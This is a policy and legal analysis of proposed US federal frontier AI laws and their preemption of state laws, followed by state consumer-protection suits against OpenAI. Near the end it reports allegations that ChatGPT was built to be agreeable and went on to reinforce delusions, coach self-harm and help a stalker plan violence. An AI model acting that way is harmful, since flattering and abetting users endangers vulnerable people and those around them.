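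Before a final order is issued, a company can challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. The hearing offers limited protection because the Secretary who issued the order also appoints the hearing officer. A company could therefore have to keep its best model off the market for six weeks without a judge reviewing the evidence. That delay may be justified when someone is using a model to attack a power grid, but a mistaken order could cost the company billions of dollars. Congress could let a judge review provisional orders within a week while leaving them in force during the review.

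The bill defines an imminent risk broadly, as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could suspend a model that poses such a risk today even if the harm might be years away. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, but Congress could settle the matter by requiring that the harm be likely within a short period.

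Emergency orders also apply to modified copies of a model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not escape an order by distilling the model into a new one. But an order can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded, so the government would have to act before a developer publishes them.

The July bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department did not have to follow any such procedure when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Had the bill been law, Anthropic could have sued if officials had acted largely because of such a risk. Officials could still use export controls this way for other reasons, such as preventing espionage, because the requirement would not apply.

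### What the states would give up

The state laws contain the July bill's basic disclosure duties but lack its licensed assessors and emergency power.

| Duty or power | SB 53 | RAISE | SB 315 | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, large tier and above |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, large tier and above |
| Government-licensed assessor | No | No | No | Yes, very large tier |
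| Emergency power to stop a model | No | No | No | Yes |

The federal text is weaker than SB 53 in some details. SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, wherever they make them. The July bill's ban covers only transparency reports, and only statements the developer knows are inaccurate. A company that falsely told reporters it had followed its framework could violate SB 53 but not the federal ban. SB 53 also requires a framework to describe how the company applies safeguards in response to its test results. The July bill's list of what a framework must contain refers to "such mitigation" but has no separate item requiring any.

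Timing is a bigger problem. The federal duties to publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor would begin a year after enactment, but the bill does not delay its ban on new state duties. If the ban covers SB 53, as Trahan's office intends, California could lose its framework rule up to a year before the federal one takes effect.

The wait for IVOs could be much longer. A very large developer doesn't have to hire one until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO with room for a client. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the rules and licensed an IVO the next day, the deadline would come about 18 months after enactment. If the Under Secretary never licensed one, the duty would never begin, and states would have given up their own audit powers without getting a working federal system in return. Congress could prevent this by leaving each state duty in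 force until the corresponding federal duty takes effect.

### Who can run an audit system

Bullock argues for federal audits partly because Illinois's auditors, who are unlicensed and paid by the companies they audit, will compete by being lenient, and partly because states lack the necessary staff. In an analysis of GAAIA for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock writes that the hacking abilities of an AI model called Mythos persuaded Trahan to support the bill. Judging whether safeguards against such abilities are adequate takes people who understand both the model and the systems it could attack.

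Bullock was writing about GAAIA, and not all of the argument applies to the July bill. Like those in Illinois, the July bill's annual compliance auditors don't need a license, though the bill sets rules on their competence, financial interests and pay. Only the IVOs that assess very large developers would need a license, so a company that spent $5 billion on AI development over three years would face nothing stricter than the annual audit.

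Licensing also doesn't change who pays the IVO, which under the July bill is apparently the very large developer that chose it. Financial auditing shows the danger of this arrangement. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid much of the company's debt. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services those auditors could sell to their clients.

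The bill counters this pressure by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The IVO can keep its license by showing that it reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections, so it has a strong reason to document any problems it finds. But the threat works only if someone discovers the failure, and an IVO would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. The market also has only about five frontier companies, so an IVO that angered one could lose a fifth of its potential business.

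Congress could have the Under Secretary assign IVOs to companies and pay the IVOs from a fund that the companies finance. Five companies paying $20 million each would raise $100 million a year. That payment would be 0.6% of the AI development budget of a company that spent just enough to reach the top tier, about $3.3 billion a year. Companies could no longer reward a lenient IVO, though they might object to opening their systems to one they had not chosen.

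Private auditors may be unnecessary when there are so few companies to assess. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposed framework, argues that a government-run assessment of roughly five frontier labs could be faster and more independent than creating a private auditing industry. But the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay very well. Private IVOs also offer some protection against political interference, because an administration would find it harder to stop an outside firm's inquiry than one run by its own employees.

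That protection is limited under the July bill because the Commerce Department controls licensing and only the Secretary can issue an emergency order. The Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the bill's sponsors took seven weeks to turn the frontier part of a 269-page draft into the July bill. They left out the $100 million a year that GAAIA would have given CAISI, so the Under Secretary would have to license and supervise IVOs without dedicated funding.

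An administration that disliked the law could therefore do a lot of damage by failing to act. The July bill gives state attorneys general copies of reports and some power to sue over missed duties, but it doesn't let them license an IVO or stop a dangerous model. A state that distrusts the Commerce Department should insist that its own audit law take effect again if the federal system stops working. For example, the statute could restore state audit duties whenever a very large developer has gone a year without a licensed IVO.

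### Stronger designs from late 2026

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act makes the exchange less risky for states, because stronger state laws would survive even if the Commerce Department did nothing. It does less to strengthen companies' duties. The revision keeps the IVOs and the blocking power but sets no binding safety standards, so Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three newest proposals.

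Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would reverse the burden of an emergency order under the July bill, which requires the Secretary to show that a model is dangerous enough to stop. CSIS recounts that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful frontier models in 2023, before the current bills.

The effect of an approval rule depends heavily on what happens when officials miss a deadline. In merger law, companies that notify the government of a large deal can generally complete it after 30 days unless officials ask for more information or sue. But a drug company can't sell a new drug just because the Food and Drug Administration missed a deadline. The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined worked like the merger rule. CAISI had to evaluate each model before release but could not block it,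 and the developer could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish on time. The institute concluded that CAISI's capacity limits how effective such a review can be. A rule like the one for drugs would avoid this weakness, but an understaffed agency could then delay harmless AI models for months.

Approval at release also comes too late for dangers that arise while a developer uses a model internally. In September, Schiff (2026) called truly independent monitors within AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions" in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*. MONITOR would leave testing to private IVOs.

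The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would test models before internal use too, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. If a model seemed unacceptably dangerous, the Secretary of Commerce could block it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long each can stay at one site so that they don't grow too close to the staff they inspect. AI evaluators would need a similar rule, along with limits on taking jobs at the companies they had tested.

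SAFE would also let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues believe that CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. The only comparable power in the July bill is the emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

Most of SAFE's duties would not take effect for 18 months, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. The July bill's frameworks and compliance audits would come sooner, but its IVO duty could take just as long, so timing is not a reason to prefer it to SAFE on assessments. In a release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Rep. Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so they could yet shorten the wait. They could first require published frameworks, which the leading companies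 already have, while the government hires its evaluators.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were considering another design in September, with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, even if no regulation mentions those steps. If a $10 million safeguard would prevent $1 billion in expected harm, a company that refused to install it would probably breach the duty, though it would pass the July bill's test if its model's benefits far outweighed the risk.

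A duty of care also leaves companies less certain about what the law requires, because a court or regulator may decide only after an accident whether a precaution was reasonable. Detailed federal standards could reduce that uncertainty by describing precautions that normally satisfy the duty. In October, Hashim and Irwin wrote that a reported bill from Sens. John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, appeared far from a deal.

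The draft that Stan described would override state AI laws, unlike MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER Act. A binding duty of care and a power to block releases would give states more in return than the July bill does, if the federal duties took effect before the state laws ended.

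## Drafting the clause that displaces state law

A clause of a few pages in a federal bill can displace a state's AI laws. Its reach depends on how it describes those laws, which companies it protects, when it takes effect and what it exempts. The 2025 and 2026 texts differ on all four points.

### The 2025 moratorium

The moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Automated decision systems included any statistical process whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision, so the ban could have applied to state rules on a bank's credit-scoring formula. States could still have enforced criminal penalties and generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable products.

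The words "otherwise regulating" made the moratorium very broad. A law that only requires a chatbot to tell users it is software hardly limits or restricts the chatbot, but it does regulate it. Bullock describes the moratorium as displacing every state AI law that was not generally applicable and replacing those laws "with essentially nothing".

The Senate's version of the moratorium applied only to states that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband money. Just before the vote, Sens. Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt state laws on subjects such as child safety and deceptive practices. A law was exempt only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company sued under a child safety law could therefore have argued that compliance cost too much, and a judge would have had to decide how much burden was acceptable. Blackburn soon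 abandoned the compromise, and the Senate struck the whole moratorium.

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws.

### What Congress can order states to do

The moratorium also raised a constitutional problem. Under the anti-commandeering rule, Congress can regulate people and companies but can't give orders to state governments.

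The Supreme Court applied the rule to state legislatures in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A 1992 federal law had forbidden states to authorize sports betting, without making the betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey wanted to let its casinos and racetracks take bets. The Court struck the federal law down because Congress had told state legislatures what laws they could pass. The Court explained that to displace state law, a federal provision must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must be best read as regulating private parties.

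A clause can pass this test even if its wording addresses the states. The 1978 airline law told states not to "enact or enforce" laws on fares, but the Court in *Murphy* treated it as valid because, in substance, it gave airlines a federal right to set their own prices.

Defenders of the moratorium could have argued that it gave AI companies a similar right to operate free of state AI rules. Opponents could have replied that Congress had told the states to stop regulating without creating a federal AI policy that the right could be part of. *Murphy* doesn't specify how much federal regulation is enough, so the outcome would have been uncertain. Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act is much safer because the rest of the bill puts duties on developers in the same three subjects.

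*Printz v. United States* (1997) similarly protects state officials. Congress had ordered local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a federal system was ready, and the Court held that Congress could not conscript them. A federal AI statute therefore can't require California's emergency office to collect federal incident reports, or make attorneys general enforce federal safety plans. It can invite them to do so, as the July bill does by letting attorneys general opt in.

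Congress can make SB 53 unenforceable but can't make California repeal it, so the law would stay in the state's code and could take effect again if the federal clause expired.

Attaching conditions to federal money, as the Senate's version of the moratorium did, avoids the anti-commandeering rule because a state can refuse the money. But the Supreme Court held in 2012 that a condition becomes coercive if a state would lose too much money by refusing. Critics of the Senate text argued that it endangered the states' existing shares of a $42 billion broadband program as well as the new money.

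### GAAIA and the two tests

For three years, GAAIA would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before deploying a model, including setting its training objectives, training it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft exempted generally applicable laws and "post-deployment activities".

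Judges can apply a phrase like this in two ways. Under a facial test, they check whether the state law's wording regulates the forbidden subject. Under a functional test, they look at what the law makes companies do in practice.

For example, a state might ban the sale of any chatbot trained on pirated books. The wording concerns sales, so the ban would probably survive a facial test. But a company could comply only by changing how it trains the model, so under a functional test the ban regulates development.

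Bullock uses the CAN-SPAM Act, the 2003 federal law on commercial email, as an example of a facial test. The Act displaces state laws that "expressly" regulate the use of email to send commercial messages. It doesn't displace a state law on trespass or contracts, which doesn't expressly regulate email even if it makes some bulk emailing unlawful.

*National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) shows how the functional test works. California barred slaughterhouses from processing pigs that could not walk or selling their meat, and required workers to kill such pigs immediately. Federal rules let inspectors examine those pigs and approve some for slaughter, and the federal meat law prohibited states from adding requirements for slaughterhouse operations. California argued that its sales ban regulated what happened to the meat after slaughter. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the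 ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". If such bans were allowed, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that broke it.

The Court distinguished state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which keep a kind of animal out of the slaughterhouse altogether and don't regulate how workers handle the animals inside. A state could design an AI law the same way. An outright ban on AI therapists, for example, would affect what developers build but wouldn't regulate how they train a model.

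Federal courts have also used functional tests under laws on appliances, vehicle emissions and trucking. In 2023, for instance, a federal appeals court struck down Berkeley, California's ban on gas pipes in new buildings. The ban didn't mention stoves, but it stopped people from using gas stoves covered by federal energy standards.

No existing federal statute uses GAAIA's phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody can be sure which test courts would have applied to it. Bullock places it between CAN-SPAM's "expressly regulates" and the much broader "relating to", which can catch a state law that merely refers to the federal subject. He expects judges to apply a functional test so that states can't avoid preemption through clever drafting. *A view from DC*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reads the phrase more narrowly, as covering only laws that target model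 development.

The draft's sponsors expected it to reach beyond frontier safety. Mollenkamp reported in Roll Call that, according to Trahan's office, the clause would displace California's AB 2013, which covers training-data disclosure, and part of SB 942, which requires large providers to help people identify AI-generated images, video and audio.

The exemption for post-deployment activities would also have caused disputes. Suppose a state orders a company to stop a chatbot already on the market from giving instructions for suicide, and the company complies by retraining the model. The state could argue that it was regulating a deployed product. The company could answer that the retrained model is a new one that hasn't been deployed yet, so the state is regulating development.

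Congress could avoid much of this by choosing the test itself. A clause limited to laws that regulate development "on their face" would be predictable but easy to evade. A clause covering laws that do so "in purpose or effect" would be hard to evade, but companies and states would need years of court decisions to learn its limits. Naming the displaced state laws in the statute would be clearer than either, but would not cover new ones. Bullock thinks future laws are the larger issue, because GAAIA would have displaced stronger measures that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

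### Section 9 of the July FRONTIER Act

Section 9 is narrower in the text that the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) published in July. No state may "adopt or enforce" a requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, or incident reporting. The section exempts rules for deployers and users, laws protecting minors, the states' own purchasing, and generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers.

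The sponsors won over at least one opponent by narrowing the clause. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had objected that GAAIA would stop states from passing even light transparency rules. It endorsed the July bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*.

Whether section 9 would displace SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 depends on the word "new", which the bill doesn't define. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, describes the bill as stopping states from passing new laws, while *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* treats the three existing laws as displaced.

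The ordinary meaning of "new" favors the states. California developers have had to report incidents since January 2026, so a state that keeps enforcing that duty after Congress acts isn't imposing a new one. Judges also try to give every word in a statute some effect, and Congress could have left "new" out if it had wanted to displace existing duties too.

The industry's best answer is that "new" means additional to the federal duties. On that reading, California's requirement to send a report to Cal OES is new because the federal bill requires no such report. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports this result, since it names the three state laws as the clause's targets. But it repeats the phrase "new substantive obligations" without explaining it, and judges usually give a sponsor's summary much less weight than the statute.

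As written, section 9 probably does not displace state duties already in force, although its sponsors apparently meant it to. The question is close enough that a developer would probably sue the first time a state tried to enforce one of those duties.

If the states won that case, they could keep their laws but not strengthen them. California could keep its 15-day reporting deadline but couldn't shorten it to 72 hours. New York's new AI office could enforce RAISE but might be unable to write rules adding to it. Companies would have to follow three frozen state laws along with the federal one, instead of the single national standard the sponsors promised.

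The word "new" would also reward states for acting quickly. A legislature that expected the bill to pass could enact strict audit duties the month before and keep them permanently. Congress can prevent this with a cutoff date earlier than the date of enactment.

Section 9 also protects companies that the bill doesn't otherwise regulate. Its parts on disclosure and audits reach few of these companies, because they cover only catastrophic risk, which by definition involves a frontier model. But its part on incident reporting lacks that limit, and a hospital that trained its own diagnostic software would count as a developer. If a state then required hospitals to report harm to patients from such software, the hospital could argue that section 9 blocked the requirement, even though nothing in the bill would require the hospital to report. The state would answer that it was regulating the hospital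 as a user.

Americans for Responsible Innovation is probably worried about this kind of case. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* warns that drafting problems could extend the clause to laws on harms to patients and consumers.

The clause also covers any state "order". In November, California sued OpenAI over its security practices. If a court ordered regular outside audits of the company's safeguards as a remedy, OpenAI could argue that the order imposed a new auditing duty and was therefore displaced. The exemption for generally applicable laws might not protect the order, because it would target an AI developer by name. Adding a sentence that preserves the ordinary remedies for breaking a generally applicable law would prevent this dispute.

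States could still get around section 9 in some ways. For example, they could ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models. But they might have no way to test for the danger, because the clause expressly displaces any state requirement that a developer obtain approval or give outsiders access for an assessment of catastrophic risk.

A state could also tell hospitals to buy only models whose developers had passed a state-approved audit. The rule would be addressed to users, but under the reasoning in *National Meat* it functions as a command to developers, and the exemption for users doesn't cover obligations on developers. If California made the same audit a condition of selling to its own agencies, the purchasing exemption would probably protect the requirement.

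### The December 2026 bills

Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act leave stronger state laws in force. A clause that preserves stronger state laws must still specify which laws count as stronger and who decides.

Under a 1999 federal law on financial privacy, a state statute remains in force if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determines that it protects consumers more than the federal law does. In an AI statute, the equivalent agency would be the Commerce Department. An administration that disliked state AI laws could find that most of them were no more protective than the federal one.

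Congress could avoid ranking the laws by letting every state requirement stand unless it conflicts with federal law. Sen. Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act takes this approach, according to Reed Smith's *Federal AI activity and the growing tension over state preemption*. If the federal deadline for a report is 72 hours and a state's is 15 days, a company can meet both by reporting to each government within 72 hours. The weaker state rule does little harm beyond requiring an additional form.

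The clause needs to define "conflict," however, because courts recognize two kinds. One arises when a company can't obey both the state and federal laws. The other arises when a state law is an obstacle to what Congress or a federal agency was trying to achieve, which can defeat a state law that is plainly stricter than the federal one.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), Alexis Geier, who was injured in a crash in a 1987 Honda without an airbag, argued that the car should have had one. Federal regulators had let carmakers choose between airbags and other automatic restraints for some 1987 models. The federal statute expressly preserved this kind of lawsuit, but the Supreme Court ruled against Geier, 5 to 4, because requiring airbags would have frustrated the regulators' plan to let companies try different devices.

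The same could happen under an AI statute with a federal floor. If the Commerce Department let developers choose among three ways of securing model weights, a state that required the strictest one might lose in court. A floor protects states more reliably if the statute provides that federal law displaces a state requirement only when a company can't comply with both. That provision should apply to the whole act. The exemptions in the July bill begin "Nothing in this section", so they don't prevent a court from finding a conflict with another section.

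### Six state laws under the four approaches

The table treats six state laws as if they were already in force when each federal clause took effect. Earlier sections describe California's SB 53 and AB 2013. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) bans developing AI for certain harmful purposes, such as producing child sexual abuse material. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with SB 189, a notice-based law. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act represents the chatbot laws that protect children. The last row is an ordinary ban on fraud.

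| State law | 2025 moratorium (House text) | GAAIA | July FRONTIER Act | December 2026 bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Displaced: regulates AI models | Displaced: governs testing before release, though incident reports might survive | Disputed: depends on "new" | Safe where it is stronger than the federal rule |
| AB 2013 | Displaced: regulates AI systems | Displaced: covers training, as Trahan's office accepts | Safe: does not concern catastrophic risk | Safe: states may go further |
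| TRAIGA | Displaced: singles out AI and carries civil penalties | Disputed: bans developing certain systems, while the clause covers models | Safe: outside the three subjects | Safe: states may go further |
| SB 189 | Displaced: regulates automated decisions | Disputed: Bullock expects displacement, but notices accompany deployment | Safe: outside the three subjects | Safe: states may go further |
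| Idaho chatbot law | Displaced: singles out AI | Disputed: filters may satisfy it without retraining | Safe: protects minors | Safe: states may go further |
| Fraud statute | Safe: treats AI like other products | Safe: generally applicable | Safe: does not target AI developers | Safe: no conflict |

The fraud statute survives under every clause, so the clauses differ mainly in how they treat laws written for AI. The moratorium displaces all five of these AI laws. GAAIA clearly displaces two, and might displace the other three if a judge used a functional test. The July bill could displace only SB 53.

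If California passed a law in 2028 requiring quarterly outside audits for catastrophic risk, the moratorium and GAAIA would suspend it until they expired. Section 9 would block it permanently, because the audit duty would be new on any reading. The December bills would let it take effect. The July bill is therefore more lenient than GAAIA toward most existing state laws, but stricter in the long run on new audit laws.

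### Sunsets, matching, waivers and triggers

Congress can limit a displacement clause in several ways, and each limit prevents a different failure.

A sunset makes the clause expire on a fixed date, so that states aren't bound forever by an outdated federal standard. GAAIA had one, but the July bill doesn't, and ARI objects that the bill would bind states permanently. Bullock worries that without state pressure, a decent federal framework from 2026 could stay in place long after advances in AI had made it inadequate.

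A sunset also gives Congress a reason to improve the federal law. In 1996 Congress displaced some state laws on credit reporting until January 1, 2004, and lenders badly wanted an extension. Congress made the displacement permanent in 2003, but in the same statute it gave consumers free annual credit reports and new protections against identity theft.

A sunset's start date matters as much as its length. If the July bill had a three-year sunset running from enactment, and its licensed assessors took 18 months to begin work, Congress would have only 18 months of evidence when it had to decide on renewal. Starting the three years when the federal duties begin would fix this. Near the end of the period, companies would still be unsure which state laws would soon return.

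Matching means displacing a state duty only where a corresponding federal duty exists. It prevents Congress from removing a protection and putting nothing in its place, as the moratorium would have done. Bullock calls this one-to-one preemption "a very reasonable compromise" and predicts that it would lead many of GAAIA's opponents to support the bill or stay neutral.

Section 9 matches state duties to federal ones by subject, regardless of whether a particular company owes the federal duty. The hypothetical software company with $40 billion in revenue and one big model must write a safety plan under SB 53 but not under the July bill, which puts it in the lowest tier. If courts accepted the sponsors' view that section 9 displaces SB 53, no law would require the company to write the plan. Strict matching would displace a state duty only for developers that owed the federal version of it.

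Waivers address a different problem, which is that a uniform rule stops every state from trying something better. Congress can keep the general rule but let an agency exempt a state that wants stricter rules, as it did for California's car emissions standards. The medical device law lets the Food and Drug Administration exempt a state requirement that is stricter than the federal one or that "compelling local conditions" justify.

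Local conditions are a poor test for granting frontier AI waivers, because a pandemic started with a model's help would threaten Ohio as much as California. A waiver should depend on whether the state rule reduces catastrophic risk and whether companies can comply with both it and the federal rule. The agency should also face a deadline, after which the state's request is granted automatically. Otherwise the agency could refuse a waiver by never answering. Congress can still revoke a waiver after it is granted, as it did with several of California's emissions waivers in June 2025.

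A trigger delays the displacement of state law until the federal rules are working. It would close the July bill's gap between the end of state duties and the start of federal ones, which ARI expects to last years in the case of private assessors. It would also give companies a reason to press the Commerce Department to act, because they would get no relief from state law until it did.

The event that triggers displacement of state law has to be hard to fake. If publishing a regulation were enough, the department could issue one page of vague rules and free companies from SB 53. For audit requirements, a better trigger would be the date a licensed assessor delivers its first full report on the developer.

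Congress combined all of these tools except a sunset in its 2016 revision of the law on toxic chemicals. A state restriction on a chemical generally stays in force until the Environmental Protection Agency finishes acting on that chemical. The federal decision then displaces state restrictions only for the risks and uses that the agency examined. States can apply for waivers, and the statute permanently preserves state restrictions imposed before April 22, 2016, two months before it became law. One drawback of this combination is that states generally can't impose new restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the agency studies it, so a slow study can leave the public without federal or state protection for several years.

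A short, workable replacement for section 9 of the July bill could bar states from enforcing a duty to disclose, audit or report on catastrophic risk against a frontier developer already performing the corresponding federal duty. The bar would apply to state rules adopted before or after the federal act. It would expire five years after the federal duty began, and a state with stricter rules could apply for a waiver.

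Under this wording, SB 53's safety plan rule would stop applying to the largest developers once their federal plans were in place. It would still apply to the software company, and the clause would not affect the hospital. Developers would not get the immediate relief the July bill offers, and some would have to comply with SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 for a year or more after Congress acted.

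## Marking out the powers the states keep

The states will probably keep most of the laws they already use against AI companies, however Congress words the displacement clause. The most important are the general bans on unfair or deceptive business practices, which every state adopted in some form long before chatbots were on the market. Between June and November 2026, at least ten states sued OpenAI under these kinds of laws, and some asked judges for orders that would control how the company develops its models.

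### How a consumer protection case works

Most UDAP laws borrow their central phrase from the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and state courts often follow the commission's reading of it. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what people buy or how they use it. If a company is selling to teenagers, the commission judges the claim by how a reasonable teenager would understand it.

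Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as "safe for teenagers" and promises that it always refers users in crisis to a hotline. The company's own testers found that it fails to do so in 12 of 100 long conversations. The word "always" is false, and most parents would care. "Safe" is harder to challenge because the company can call it an opinion. The attorney general would answer that nobody who had read the test results could honestly hold that opinion. Even if the company dropped both claims, its silence about the failures could be a misleading omission.

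A practice can be unfair without any false statement. In 1994, Congress defined an unfair practice as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Self-harm is a substantial injury, and parents can't avoid a defect they don't know about. The practice in question is releasing the chatbot without a reliable hotline referral, which has little benefit if the repair is cheap. The company would point to everything the chatbot does for students, but those benefits don't come from the defect.

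Some states use an older, looser test whose criteria include whether a practice offends public policy. California's Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" practices, so a business that breaks almost any other law can violate this one too.

An attorney general usually has less to prove than an injured customer. In most states the office doesn't have to show that anyone believed the advertisement or lost money, or that the company meant to deceive. Iowa's statute drops all of these requirements when the attorney general seeks an injunction or refunds, except in cases about concealed facts. Penalties often require more proof. In Florida, they apply only if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, and the internal test results would be the best evidence of that.

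To get such evidence, the attorney general can demand documents and testimony before suing. California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A company can respond slowly or ask a judge to narrow such a demand. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

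If the state wins, a judge can order the company to change its conduct, refund its customers and pay civil penalties. If 40,000 families in one state had each paid $20 a month for six months, full refunds would come to $4.8 million. Penalties can be much larger because the statutes set them per violation. If each family counted as one violation, the maximum would be $100 million in California, where the basic cap is $2,500, and $1.6 billion in Iowa, where it is $40,000. If the judge counted the whole advertising campaign as one violation, the maximum would be only $2,500 or $40,000, so the two sides fight hard over how to count violations.

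### State suits against AI companies

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. The state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. It seeks damages, the company's profits and up to $10,000 per violation, and the Attorney General's Office also wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

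On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Opsahl (2026) reported in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* that Iowa's Brenna Bird sued separately because she wanted to use her state's consumer fraud act, and Nebraska's Mike Hilgers because he wanted a Nebraska jury to decide what harm Nebraskans had suffered. Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be "foolish" to wait for Congress.

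None of these suits had reached a verdict by early December. The litigation against Meta is the best guide to how they might end. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report by the newsletter Platformer, calls it the template for the October cases. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had told the public its platforms were safe for children when it knew they weren't, and awarded $375 million in penalties. New Mexico caps penalties at $5,000 per violation, so the jury must have counted at least 75,000 violations. In August a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. Meta has also agreed to a settlement with a larger group of states that could cost it up to $18 billion.

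OpenAI will probably argue, as Meta did, that the First Amendment protects what its product shows to users and that the people who were hurt were already in crisis. Neither argument helps much against a false-advertising claim. The First Amendment doesn't protect false commercial statements, and a state suing over a lie about safety can often win without proving that the lie injured anyone. Both defenses are stronger against claims that ChatGPT's answers caused harm.

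A state can also get results without a trial. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarizing patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures and to tell customers about known harmful uses. When a company overstates its chatbot's safety but nobody has been hurt, an agreement like this may be the most likely outcome.

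### The other powers

Laws protecting minors can require safeguards even from a company that has promised none. Nebraska's suit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (Carolino, 2026). Since January 2026 California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for suicidal users and to remind minors to take breaks. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

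States can also regulate the businesses and people who use AI, whoever built the model. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring or promotion, and has required them to notify workers when they use it for such decisions. An employer can't avoid liability by blaming its software vendor, so it has a reason to ask the vendor for test results. The law therefore also gives developers some incentive to test their models for discrimination.

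Older civil rights laws apply to the same conduct in other markets. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations paid Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims that its AI underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Privacy law covers what companies do with the data they collect. After hackers took names, email addresses and locations in a November 2025 breach, a California resident sued OpenAI and its contractor Mixpanel for failing to protect the data (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, 2025). The plaintiff wants damages and better security, and neither this case nor the Earnest settlement depends on how much computing went into a model.

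Tort law lets injured people sue for themselves. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who says that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. She also says that OpenAI acknowledged her warning as "extremely serious and troubling" but took no follow-up action. She claims negligence, design defect and failure to warn. A court deciding a design defect claim must ask whether the company should have built its product differently, so tort suits raise the same boundary problem as enforcement by attorneys general.

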